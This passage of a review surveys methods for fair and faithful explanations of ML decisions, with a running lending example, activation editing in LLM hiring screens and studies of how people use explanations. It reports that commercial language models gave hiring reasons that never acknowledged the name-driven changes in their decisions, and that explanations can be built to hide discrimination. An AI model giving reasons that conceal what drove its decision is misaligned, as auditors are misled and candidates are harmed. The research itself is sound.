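| COMPAS | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.142 | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.669 | 0.627 | 0.676 |
| Bank marketing | 0.076 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.538 | 0.449 | 0.534 |

FairX reduced the distance between explanations from 0.17–0.19 to 0.03–0.07. No other method reduced it nearly as much, but none of the others was designed to. The ordinary constraint left a smaller equalized odds gap than FairX on the Adult and bank data, though it lowered F1 somewhat. FairX left a smaller gap on the German data, but results there varied by about 0.1 between test runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

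The COMPAS results are doubtful. Models that predict reoffending from these data usually get about two thirds of cases right, so an F1 of 0.967 suggests that one of the inputs revealed the outcome. The distance between explanations for the uncorrected model also differs between experiments. It is 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 in a separate experiment testing which parts of FairX matter, where the full method reduced it by only 24%, to 0.023.

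Across all 140 trained models, the equalized odds gap accounted for only 6% of the variation in the distance between explanations, so a developer who cares about both has to measure both. Training also takes roughly 8 to 16 times as long, because the method recalculates the explanations at every step.

Zhao and colleagues had pursued a similar aim in 2023 with a training method that narrows gaps in explanation quality between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* puts it in the same category as a 2025 method by Germino and colleagues, which saves time by training a second network to estimate SHAP values.

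### Removing a protected attribute without strengthening its proxies

When developers delete a protected attribute, the retrained model may rely more on proxies for that attribute. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) avoid this by keeping the attribute during training and removing its influence afterwards.

Suppose the loan officers had ignored postcodes and simply taken ten points off everyone in group B. If the lender fitted a linear model to the officers' scores for the twenty applicants without using group, the model would take off 3.7 points for a flagged postcode, because postcode partly reveals group. Each year in the job would also be worth 4.4 points instead of 4, because group A has more years on average. The method has two steps:

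1. Train a model that includes group. It learns the officers' real rule, 50 + 4 × years, minus 10 for group B.
2. Score each applicant as a member of each group, and average the scores according to the groups' shares of the population:

   ŷ(x) = Σ P(z) × y(x, z), summed over the groups z

Half of the applicants belong to group B, so everyone loses five points and postcode has no effect. The group B applicant with four years in the job and a flagged postcode scores 61 and gets the loan, but would be refused with 58.6 under the model that left out group. The lender would also have to lower its threshold to 55, since otherwise the five-point loss would exclude people with three years in the job.

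Grabowicz and colleagues compared this method with the reductions method under four constraints and with two other ordinary methods. One of these was reweighing, which gives training records different weights so that group and outcome become unrelated. They used the COMPAS, German credit and Adult data, and exaggerated the racial bias in COMPAS by deleting 500 records of African Americans who hadn't reoffended.

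Most of the ordinary methods produced a smaller demographic parity gap than this method did. But this method was generally more accurate, and the others either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of inputs correlated with it, such as age and previous offences.

A simulation shows how an ordinary fairness constraint can make a model rely on a new proxy. One input affected the outcome and was correlated with group, while a second had no effect on the outcome. As the second input's correlation with group increased, the reductions method gave it more weight, because the model could use it to offset the first input and satisfy the constraint. Grabowicz and colleagues cite a warning by Lipton and colleagues that a hiring model favouring women without using sex may penalise features that are more common among men, and so reject women with short hair or programming skills.

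The method doesn't help with the lender's problem, because the officers penalised postcodes, not groups, and removing the influence of group would leave the whole penalty in place. Grabowicz and colleagues would have the lender either leave out an unfairly influenced input or correct it first. For example, if racial discrimination has lowered some applicants' salaries, the lender would predict salary from skills and race, average out race, and use the corrected salary in the loan model. Someone still has to decide which inputs need this treatment, and Grabowicz and colleagues warn that skipping this step leaves indirect discrimination in place.

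### Letting people correct explanations

People can also review explanations one at a time. Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, adapted an existing method for correcting a model through its explanations. In each round:

1. The system trains a model on the labelled cases and selects the unlabelled case with the score closest to the decision threshold.
2. A person checks the prediction and corrects it if it is wrong.
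3. If the prediction is right, the person looks at its SHAP explanation. The explanation counts as biased if being a woman contributed to an unfavourable decision, or being a man to a favourable one.
4. If the explanation is biased, the system adds a copy of the case with the opposite sex and the same outcome to the training data.

The system also shows the person several fairness measures before and after each round, and warns them if a correction made the measures worse.

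Heidrich and colleagues tested the method on the German credit data with 550 labelled cases, 150 unlabelled cases and 300 test cases. A program that always applied the rule in step 3 replaced the person. Over 100 rounds, it corrected about 35 predictions and 30 explanations. The table compares the result with an uncorrected random forest and with reweighing. Fairness gaps closer to zero are better.

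| Measure | Uncorrected | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.124 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.262 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCaipi beat reweighing on everything except demographic parity, which reweighing is designed to equalise. But the evidence is thin. The test set probably contains only about 60 women with good credit, so one more approval would change the equal opportunity gap by almost 2 points. FairCaipi also received corrected labels, and Heidrich and colleagues didn't test a version that corrected labels but not explanations, so the improvement may come partly from the corrected labels.

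In the lending example, step 3 would never find a biased explanation, because group isn't an input. Heidrich and colleagues expect the same difficulty whenever bias works through other features. If a reviewer could mark the postcode as unfair, the result would depend on the labels. Suppose the officers rejected a group B applicant with three years in the job and a flagged postcode. A reviewer who trusted the officers would accept the rejection as correct, and the system would add a copy of the case with an unflagged postcode and the same rejection. The model would learn to treat the two kinds of area equally by rejecting more people from unflagged areas. A reviewer who knew the applicant would repay would instead correct the label at step 2, which is much more useful.

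### Editing demographic information inside language models

A language model that screens CVs can infer race and sex from a name, a pronoun or a college, and it has no column for either that a developer could delete. It encodes this information in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text at each layer. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so researchers can look for the direction that separates two groups and edit it.

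In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested whether instructions could prevent bias in hiring decisions. They gave models real CVs of IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns, and added one of four anti-bias prompts. These ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity. In simple tests, the prompts kept the gaps in interview rates between Black and white candidates close to zero.

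The gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase about diversity from the company's text.

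Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a CV under a Black woman's name, citing twenty years of experience, and rejected the same CV under a white man's name, partly because of its "outdated resume format". Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which the decision changed with the name or pronouns, and none of the explanations acknowledged this, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed the problem.

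Their alternative edits the model's activations as it runs:

1. Run the model on invented texts that mention people from each group, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide by the standard deviation of the activations. Scaled to length 1, the result is the direction u for race or gender.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
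4. Whenever the model processes a text, move every activation v to that midpoint:

   v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

The activation's position along the direction is ⟨v, u⟩. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the edit sets every position to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Setting the position to zero is simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Across four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and to less than 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs that contained no names but listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit, using the race direction found from the invented texts, removed most of that difference. A college can signal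 things other than race, but this result suggests that race was a large part of the models' preference.

The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge, and the interview rates come from the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
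| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by interviewing more white candidates would raise the overall rate by only 6 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to adjust its selection standard afterwards.

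They compared the edit with prompts, but not with an ordinary fairness constraint, such as fine-tuning the model with a penalty on the gap in interview rates. The edit, by contrast, requires no retraining or hiring data. But it also masks group membership, so it carries the same risk as masking names in a hate speech classifier. A model that moderates posts or reads medical notes may need information about whom a text describes.

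An edit that works on one prompt may also fail on another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), whom Karvonen and Marks cite, used a different technique to erase race from two small models. The technique cut the bias by about half but generalised poorly to prompts with different wording.

Karvonen and Marks also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. People can often label these features, for instance as "female names". The researchers estimated how much each feature influenced the choice between "yes" and "no" in simple tests where the models appeared unbiased. Models with more race and gender features among the most influential tended to show larger gaps when later tested in realistic settings. For models that wrote out their reasons, an analysis of later layers found demographic features even though the reasons didn't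 mention them.

That would be a valuable warning sign if it held up, but they didn't draw strong conclusions because they had tested few models and could have run the analysis in so many ways that they might have found a pattern by chance. When they tried to use the features to predict which anti-bias prompts would fail, the results were inconsistent.

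## Testing whether the explanations can be relied on

A wrong explanation may lead a developer to remove the wrong input or an auditor to approve a biased model. Wrong explanations can also harm one group more than another. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that diagnoses patients partly from irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. The explanations for men reveal this, so doctors rely on their own judgement instead. The explanations for women wrongly attribute the model's diagnoses to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

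### Fidelity gaps between groups

One way to measure fidelity is to use the explanation to predict the model's decisions and count how often the predictions are right. Suppose someone explains the lending decisions with the rule "approve anyone with four or more years in the job". The rule matches the decisions for nine of the ten people in group A and eight of the ten in group B, a fidelity gap of 10 percentage points.

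Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved how such errors distort a fairness audit. Let f(x) be 1 if the model approves person x, and e(x) be 1 if the explanation predicts approval. Then

approval gap according to e − approval gap according to f = (average of e − f in group A) − (average of e − f in group B)

The rule wrongly predicts one rejection in group A, an average error of −0.1. In group B it wrongly predicts one rejection and one approval, which cancel out. An auditor who relied on the rule would therefore find a gap of 20 points instead of 30.

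An explanation can have equal fidelity across groups and still be wrong. The rule "approve anyone with five or more years" matches nine of the ten decisions in each group and reproduces the 30-point gap exactly, but it leaves out the postcode, which causes the gap.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on logistic regressions and neural networks that did not use the protected attribute. LIME and SHAP explained individual predictions, while a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, approximated the whole model. The table shows LIME's fidelity gaps in percentage points. Where there are five racial groups, the gap is the average over all pairs of groups.

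| Data | Prediction | Groups | Gap between groups, logistic regression | Gap between groups, neural network | Worst group's shortfall from the average, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | Two sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Law students | Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Intensive care | Death | Two sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Defendants | Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

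LIME fits a linear model around each person, so it imitates a logistic regression well for everyone. It imitated the neural networks less well. Average fidelity was above 85% throughout, but checking only the average would have missed the 21-point shortfall among law students.

The group with the worst explanations can be the majority. On the Adult data it was men, who make up two thirds of the records. This can be inferred because a group's shortfall from the average explanation quality equals the gap between the two groups times the other group's share of the records. Here the shortfall is a third of the gap, so the group with worse explanations must make up two thirds of the records.

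SHAP's fidelity gaps were zero when it used all the features, because its contributions always add up to the model's output. A zero gap therefore doesn't show that SHAP divides the output correctly. For the applicant with 56 points, the interventional and conditional methods disagree about the postcode, but both sets of contributions add up to −8, so both would have a gap of zero. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable.

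Dai and colleagues used measures that can find fault with SHAP:

- **Fidelity.** Keep the five most important features fixed, add a little random noise to the others, and record how much the prediction moves. It should barely move if the other features really are unimportant. For logistic regressions, they also checked the top five features against the model's largest weights.
- **Stability.** Add a little noise to all of a person's features and see how much the explanation changes.
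- **Consistency.** Repeat the calculation for the same person and see whether the explanation changes.
- **Sparsity.** Count the features that make more than a negligible contribution.

One study used six explanation methods to compare explanation quality between the sexes in the German credit data and in data on school students, and between racial groups in COMPAS. Of 162 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant difference between groups, including 11 on the noise test of fidelity and 11 on sparsity. These differences appeared in 33% of the comparisons for integrated gradients, 30% for SHAP and 11% for LIME. SHAP therefore did worse than LIME, the reverse of what Balagopalan and colleagues found.

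Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 162 tests, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which. Each test compared only five averages per group, from five random splits of the same data. With so few values, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. A strict correction for 162 tests would require a p-value of about 0.0003, and Dai and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of tests. A difference in sparsity may also be harmless, since a model may really use more features for one group.

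### Where the gaps come from

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes of fidelity gaps between groups by simulating 20,000 people and changing one property of the data at a time. They tested only LIME. The table shows the largest gap for each change, always with a neural network.

| Change to the data | Largest gap, percentage points |
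|---|---|
| The same input has a different effect on the outcome in each group | 27.6 |
| The training data leave out part of the disadvantaged group's range on one input | 4.5 |
| The disadvantaged group makes up a small share of the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks an input that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

The fidelity gap was 27.6 points when the network didn't have the protected attribute as an input and 5.9 points when it did. One likely reason is that, without the attribute, the network worked out people's groups from the other inputs and switched between two patterns, which a linear approximation can't follow. The logistic regressions had gaps below 1 point only because they were too simple to learn the different patterns. A model that is wrong about one group can therefore still have a small fidelity gap.

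On the Adult data, the neural network's gap between men and women was 7.8 points with sex as an input and 6.7 without it. This partly contradicted the simulations, so adding or leaving out the protected attribute isn't a dependable remedy.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to shrink the fidelity gaps by training LIME's local models twice, the second time with extra weight on cases the first attempt got wrong. For neural networks this helped on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Training the decision tree on equal numbers from each group rarely helped. In a simulation of law school admissions, they estimated that fidelity gaps could lead to wrong decisions about more than 200 of 60,000 applicants. They took the figures for how people respond to explanations from a study of a different task.

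### Equal reasoning

Explanations of equal quality can still reveal that a model reasons differently about different groups. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey, Popoola and Sheppard propose a condition for fair explanations. Let E(X) be a person's explanation and R the features relevant to the task, which exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. For every value r, they require

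P(E(X) | R = r, G = A) = P(E(X) | R = r, G = B)

People with the same relevant features should receive the same range of explanations in both groups. Suppose only years in the job are relevant, and four applicants each have three years. By the interventional method, the postcode adds 4 points for the one applicant in group A. In group B, it adds 4 points for one applicant and subtracts 6 for each of the other two. The lender fails this condition, and would meet it by dropping the postcode penalty.

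However, if the lender persuades an auditor that postcode is relevant, it passes without changing anything, because two people with the same years and postcode get the same explanation whatever their group. The result therefore depends on which features are considered relevant, much as individual fairness depends on the choice of distance.

One of the five axioms that Popoola and Sheppard draw from this condition also seems to conflict with it, because the axiom compares the explanations of whole groups without holding the relevant features fixed. The lender would violate this axiom even without the postcode penalty, since group A has more years in the job and its average contribution from years is 4 points higher.

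Researchers have proposed several measures of procedural fairness based on explanations:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| REF and VEF (Zhao and colleagues) | The share of each group whose explanations reach a set quality, or the average quality | Accurate explanations of unfair reasoning |
| GPF (Wang and colleagues) | The attributions of similar people from different groups | Bias through any feature used to decide who is similar |
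| EDiff (Germino and colleagues) | One person's attributions before and after changing the recorded group | Proxies |
| GESD (Popoola and Sheppard) | How much each group's attributions change when noise is added to the inputs | Stable explanations of unfair reasoning |

The lender's EDiff is exactly zero because group isn't an input. Results can also depend on the explanation method. On data about reoffending, GESD showed no significant difference between groups with SHAP alone (p = 0.96), but a significant one with the average of SHAP and LIME (p = 0.002).

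### Three mechanisms and a six-step audit

Popoola and Sheppard describe three ways in which unfair explanations arise:

- **The model's learned patterns.** If the data under-represent a group or record past discrimination, the model learns different patterns for that group, and accurate explanations reflect them. The remedy is to change the data or the model.
- **A mismatch between explanation and model.** An approximation such as LIME may fit worse where a group's cases are rare or the model's behaviour is complicated. The remedy is a readable model or direct access to the model.
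- **Unequal ability to act.** Advice to earn $15,000 more may be accurate and still be out of reach for people who face barriers to better-paid work. The remedy is better advice, tested with the people who will receive it.

Simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that having too few records, the supposed starting point of the first mechanism, matters little on its own. For models without the protected attribute, the gap stayed near 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up half of the training data or only 5%.

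Popoola and Sheppard's survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cites some evidence that doesn't support these claims. It credits Begley and colleagues with finding that SHAP and LIME explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. But they divided the gap between groups among a model's inputs, using the Adult and COMPAS data. They used no medical data and didn't compare the quality of explanations between groups. The survey also cites Mhasawade and colleagues for a result about combining SHAP and LIME, although they tested only LIME. The measurements by Balagopalan and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues are better evidence that explanation quality can differ between groups.

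The survey's audit has six steps. Applied to the lender, they give mixed results:

| Step | What the auditor does | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measures outcome fairness | Approval gap of 30 points, equal opportunity gap of 37.5 |
| 2 | Compares explanations between groups | Differences among people with equal years in the job |
| 3 | Changes each person's recorded group and compares explanations | No difference |
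| 4 | Compares the burden of recourse | 2.0 extra years for group A and 1.8 for group B among rejected people, or 0.4 and 0.9 over all members |
| 5 | Repeats steps 2 to 4 on later or different data | Requires later applicants |
| 6 | Tests whether people in each group understand the explanations and know how to contest a decision | Requires real applicants |

Popoola and Sheppard treat the first four steps, which software can carry out, as the minimum, and recommend the last two for high-stakes decisions. Step 1 reveals the problem immediately, but an auditor who ran only step 3 would clear the lender, as would one who ran only step 4 and averaged only over rejected people.

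### What an explanation can certify

Suppose half of a second lender's applicants live in unflagged areas and have permanent jobs, and the other half live in flagged areas and have temporary jobs. Two models each start everyone at 65 points. Model 1 subtracts ten for a flagged postcode, and Model 2 subtracts ten for a temporary job. Both give 65 points to everyone in the first half and 55 to everyone in the second, so their scores match for every applicant the lender has seen.

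The table explains the score of someone with 55 points, which is 5 below the average.

| Method | Model | Postcode | Temporary job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Model 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Interventional | Model 2 | 0 | −5 |
| Conditional | Model 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Conditional | Model 2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The interventional attributions differ because they depend on how the models would score combinations that no applicant has, such as a flagged postcode and a permanent job. The conditional attributions use only combinations that occur, so they can't distinguish a model that penalises postcodes from one that doesn't. If someone from a flagged area later applies with a permanent job, then with a threshold of 60, Model 1 will reject them and Model 2 will approve them.

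In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanation methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". Their proof sketch covers methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. They argue that any such method can give identical explanations for a fair model and an unfair one, because the two models can agree on every case the auditor submits and differ on other people.

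The claim is broader than the proof, which doesn't cover post-hoc methods that use information from inside the model, such as integrated gradients. The proof also assumes that the auditor never submits a case on which the models differ. The second lender has only four possible combinations of postcode and job type, and an auditor who could test them all would know exactly what the model does. With hundreds of inputs, nobody can test every combination, so the claim is more persuasive for such models.

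The survey is also inconsistent about its main precedent, a paper by Anders and colleagues. Its introduction credits them with proving that no post-hoc method meeting certain axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but a later section describes their result as a set of specific constructions rather than a universal theorem. The general claim therefore rests on Popoola and Sheppard's own argument.

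Some researchers conclude that a post-hoc audit provides a lower bound on procedural fairness, but "a lower bound on unfairness" would be more accurate, since an audit can find a problem but can't show that there are no others. Others have shown that developers can deliberately make explanations hide discrimination, so auditors have another reason not to treat an explanation that shows no discrimination as proof of fairness.

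### Criteria that disagree

Even an honest developer has to decide what counts as a faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three published criteria for faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The first criterion, **infidelity**, tests whether attributions predict how the score changes when the inputs change:

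infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions, s is the score, and I is the amount subtracted from each input. A lower result is better. If the lending applicant with 56 points had one year less in the job, the score would fall by 4 points. The scoring formula's weight for years, 4, predicts this exactly, but the applicant's interventional SHAP value for years, −2, wrongly predicts a rise of 2 points. SHAP does badly on this test because its values show how an applicant differs from the average, not the effect of changing an input.

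The other two criteria apply to explanations that only name the most important features. **Sufficiency** is the drop in the score when the model is given only those features, and a small drop is better. **Comprehensiveness** is the drop when the model is given everything except those features, and a large drop is better.

Suppose a bank predicts a 90% risk of default for someone with a flagged postcode, a short time in the job and large debts. For different parts of this information, it predicts:

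| Information the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Postcode only | 80% |
| Short time in the job only | 50% |
| Short time in the job and debts | 90% |
| Postcode and debts | 80% |

If the bank names the postcode as the main reason, sufficiency is 10 points and comprehensiveness is 0. If it names the short time in the job, sufficiency is 40 points and comprehensiveness is 10. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, so the postcode scores better on the first measure and the time in the job scores better on the second. A bank that didn't want to mention postcodes could choose comprehensiveness and truthfully report that its explanation scored better.

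Shanklin and colleagues think the setting should guide the choice of criterion. They ask auditors to justify which altered cases they test, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. American lenders, for example, must notify rejected applicants of the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined an American bank's proposal to choose those reasons by average Shapley contribution, and found that the law and the purpose of the notices justify some parts of the procedure but do not settle others.

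### Reasons stated by language models

A language model can give reasons for its answer, and a reader may assume they explain how it reached that answer. If changing only the name on a CV changes the answer, the name affected it, and reasons that omit the name are incomplete.

The reasons were incomplete in this way in all 63 cases that Karvonen and Marks examined in their hiring experiments. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate of acknowledgement could still be almost 5%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Relying on stated reasons would still be unwise when a researcher can run the test directly.

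*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists language models as an open problem. Popoola and Sheppard worry that a model's written reasoning may show demographic bias even when its answers don't, and that training a model to behave acceptably may suppress explanations that are accurate but sensitive.

### Readable models, internal access and outcome tests

One way to address these problems is to use a model that people can read. If a bank replaced its neural network with the decision tree that imitates it, fidelity would no longer be an issue, because the tree would make the decisions, though the bank might lose some accuracy. Popoola and Sheppard rate readable models as able to meet four of their five axioms by design and the fifth partly. But not every readable model meets them, as the lending formula shows.

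Auditors can also ask for access to the model. Reading the second lender's formula would show whether it penalised postcodes or temporary jobs. Access to the training data would show that the first lender's model learned from loan officers' decisions. An auditor should check that the model under inspection is the one in use, for example by rerunning a random sample of past applications and comparing the results with the decisions the lender sent.

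Outcome tests don't require a readable model or a faithful explanation, but they can miss unfair reasoning. Across eight datasets, Wang and colleagues, who proposed GPF, found models with fair outcomes but unfair procedures, as well as models with fair procedures but unfair outcomes. Audits should therefore test both. Outcome testing also has to continue after the audit, because two models that made the same decision for every past applicant may treat the next one differently.

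## Giving explanations to decision-makers and affected people

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers have run experiments on whether explanations help people notice unfairness, whether they change how fair people think a system is, and whether people who see them make fairer decisions. An explanation can have one of these effects without having the others.

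### Noticing unfairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained two models on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In the first, being African American raised the predicted risk. For the second, they adjusted the data to reduce this bias, which cut the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. They recruited 160 American crowd workers and gave each of them predictions for six defendants from one of the models, with one of four styles of explanation:

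- **Influence:** how strongly each feature counts in the model.
- **Demographic:** the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome.
- **Sensitivity:** the changes to the defendant's features that would reverse the prediction.
- **Case-based:** the outcomes of the most similar past defendants.

Participants rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. For two of the six defendants, changing the recorded race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these two predictions less fair than the other four, and rated the adjusted model fairer than the original. Sensitivity explanations helped participants distinguish the two kinds of case better than influence explanations did (p = 0.02), probably because they showed directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

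A third of the participants didn't object to using race to predict crime, and they didn't rate the original model as less fair. An explanation showing that a model uses race won't necessarily make people think this is wrong.

Dodge and colleagues also concluded that sensitivity explanations are the most effective at exposing this kind of unfairness, but the evidence for that is weaker. The relevant effect was not significant (p = 0.66) until they added participants' prior views to the analysis, which lowered the p-value to 0.03. They tried several versions of that analysis, and only 20 people saw each combination of model and explanation.

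These participants could see race among the inputs. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared this situation with the harder case of a model that uses a proxy in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They took real loans from Prosper, an online lending platform, and invented a gender for each borrower so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time. One kind of model used gender, while the other instead used an invented university, which was sometimes a women's college.

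The analysis covered 350 participants, who predicted whether each of ten applicants would repay on time. Everyone saw the model's prediction, and 206 also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to it. Participants then read that the model had favoured men so strongly that it failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those with a university model also saw which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

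Before the disclosures, the charts helped people recognise the unfairness when the list included gender, but made no significant difference when it included the proxy. People given a university model rated it less fair after learning about both the bias and the colleges, whether or not they saw charts. Among those who saw charts, learning about the bias alone lowered the rating. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but still didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the prediction was discriminatory.

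A loan officer would have the same problem. The chart for a rejected applicant would show that a flagged postcode took ten points off the score. It wouldn't show that most residents of flagged areas belong to group B, so the lender would have to supply that information separately.

### Perceived fairness

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how explanations affect people's sense of justice. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight, or froze their bank account. Dodge and colleagues later reused the study's four styles of explanation.

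Three studies in Britain examined how the style of explanation affects whether people see algorithmic decisions as fair. In the first, 19 people talked through cases in a laboratory. In the second, 325 people judged 12 cases online, and each person saw either a single style of explanation or none. The style generally made no significant difference, except on two questions about loans. In the third, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same loan and insurance cases, and this time case-based explanations made decisions seem less fair than sensitivity explanations did.

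People therefore seem to react to the style of an explanation mainly when they can compare several styles. A rejected applicant usually gets one letter from one lender, a situation closer to the second study than to the third.

Participants who said they understood a decision process also tended to call it fair, with a correlation of 0.40. Understanding a process may improve people's opinion of it, but people may also be more willing to say they understand a decision they agree with.

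Binns and colleagues used only cases that ended badly for the person concerned, and they invented the explanations without using a real model. They could therefore measure how fair people thought the decisions were, but not whether people were right. A lower rating is the correct response to a biased system. Deck and colleagues quote a review by Starke and colleagues reporting that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was biased.

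Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed how much perceived fairness can differ from actual outcomes. Participants used short biographies and an AI recommendation to decide whether someone was a professor or a teacher. One group saw recommendations from a model that relied on gendered words, which LIME highlighted. A second group saw recommendations from a model that relied on job-relevant words, and a third saw no explanation.

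The two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes, so their outcomes were equally unfair. But people rated the one with highlighted gendered words as significantly less fair. A company could have improved its rating by switching to the other model, without correcting any decisions.

### Decisions made with explanations

People in that experiment also overrode more recommendations when they thought the model was unfair. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted relevant words. Those overrides were no more accurate, and none of the three groups was significantly more accurate than the others.

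The overrides still changed who suffered from the errors. Suppose an AI labels four women as teachers, and two of them are really professors. Someone who suspects bias and overrides two of the four labels at random will, on average, correct one and make another wrong. There are still two errors, but now one is a professor labeled as a teacher and the other is a teacher labeled as a professor. If the AI rarely mislabels male professors as teachers, the gap between men and women in the rate of that error has narrowed.

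Schoeffer and colleagues found that highlighting gendered words led people to override stereotyped recommendations, whether or not those were correct, which reduced the gaps in error rates. Highlighting relevant words led people to reinforce the stereotypes, which widened the gaps. Even an accurate explanation can therefore do harm if it makes a biased model look reasonable.

Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the approval rate for women by the rate for men. The models' ratio was 0.67 in every condition, and participants' decisions were always more equal than that. But with both kinds of model, participants who saw charts made less equal decisions than those who didn't, because they approved fewer women. This happened even though participants with the gender model had noticed that it was unfair.

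Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Without charts, people relied on their own opinions of universities, but with charts, some adopted the model's bias and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after reading about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

After the disclosures, people with charts and a university model approved more women, and their decisions became more equal. But they did not do significantly better than people who had seen neither charts nor disclosures, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the damage from the charts. The disclosures also told participants what the researchers were concerned about, which may have led some to approve more women.

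The charts made people more accurate by the researchers' measure, but that measure is hard to interpret. The researchers had invented the borrowers' genders, so they had to estimate the correct answers, and their estimates assumed that women repaid less often. A participant who rejected more women could score better just by sharing that assumption.

### The parole experiment

The most encouraging result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. In 2026, Daish, Dix and colleagues reported an experiment with 48 Americans, divided equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. None of them needed any expertise. They read profiles of parole candidates and decided whether to grant parole in three conditions, in varying order:

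1. alone, for 8 decisions
2. with an AI recommendation, for 16 decisions
3. with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, for 32 decisions.

The researchers built the profiles from the COMPAS data and added photographs. They assigned each criminal history to candidates of both sexes and both races, so reoffending rates were the same in every group and the profiles didn't encourage stereotypes.

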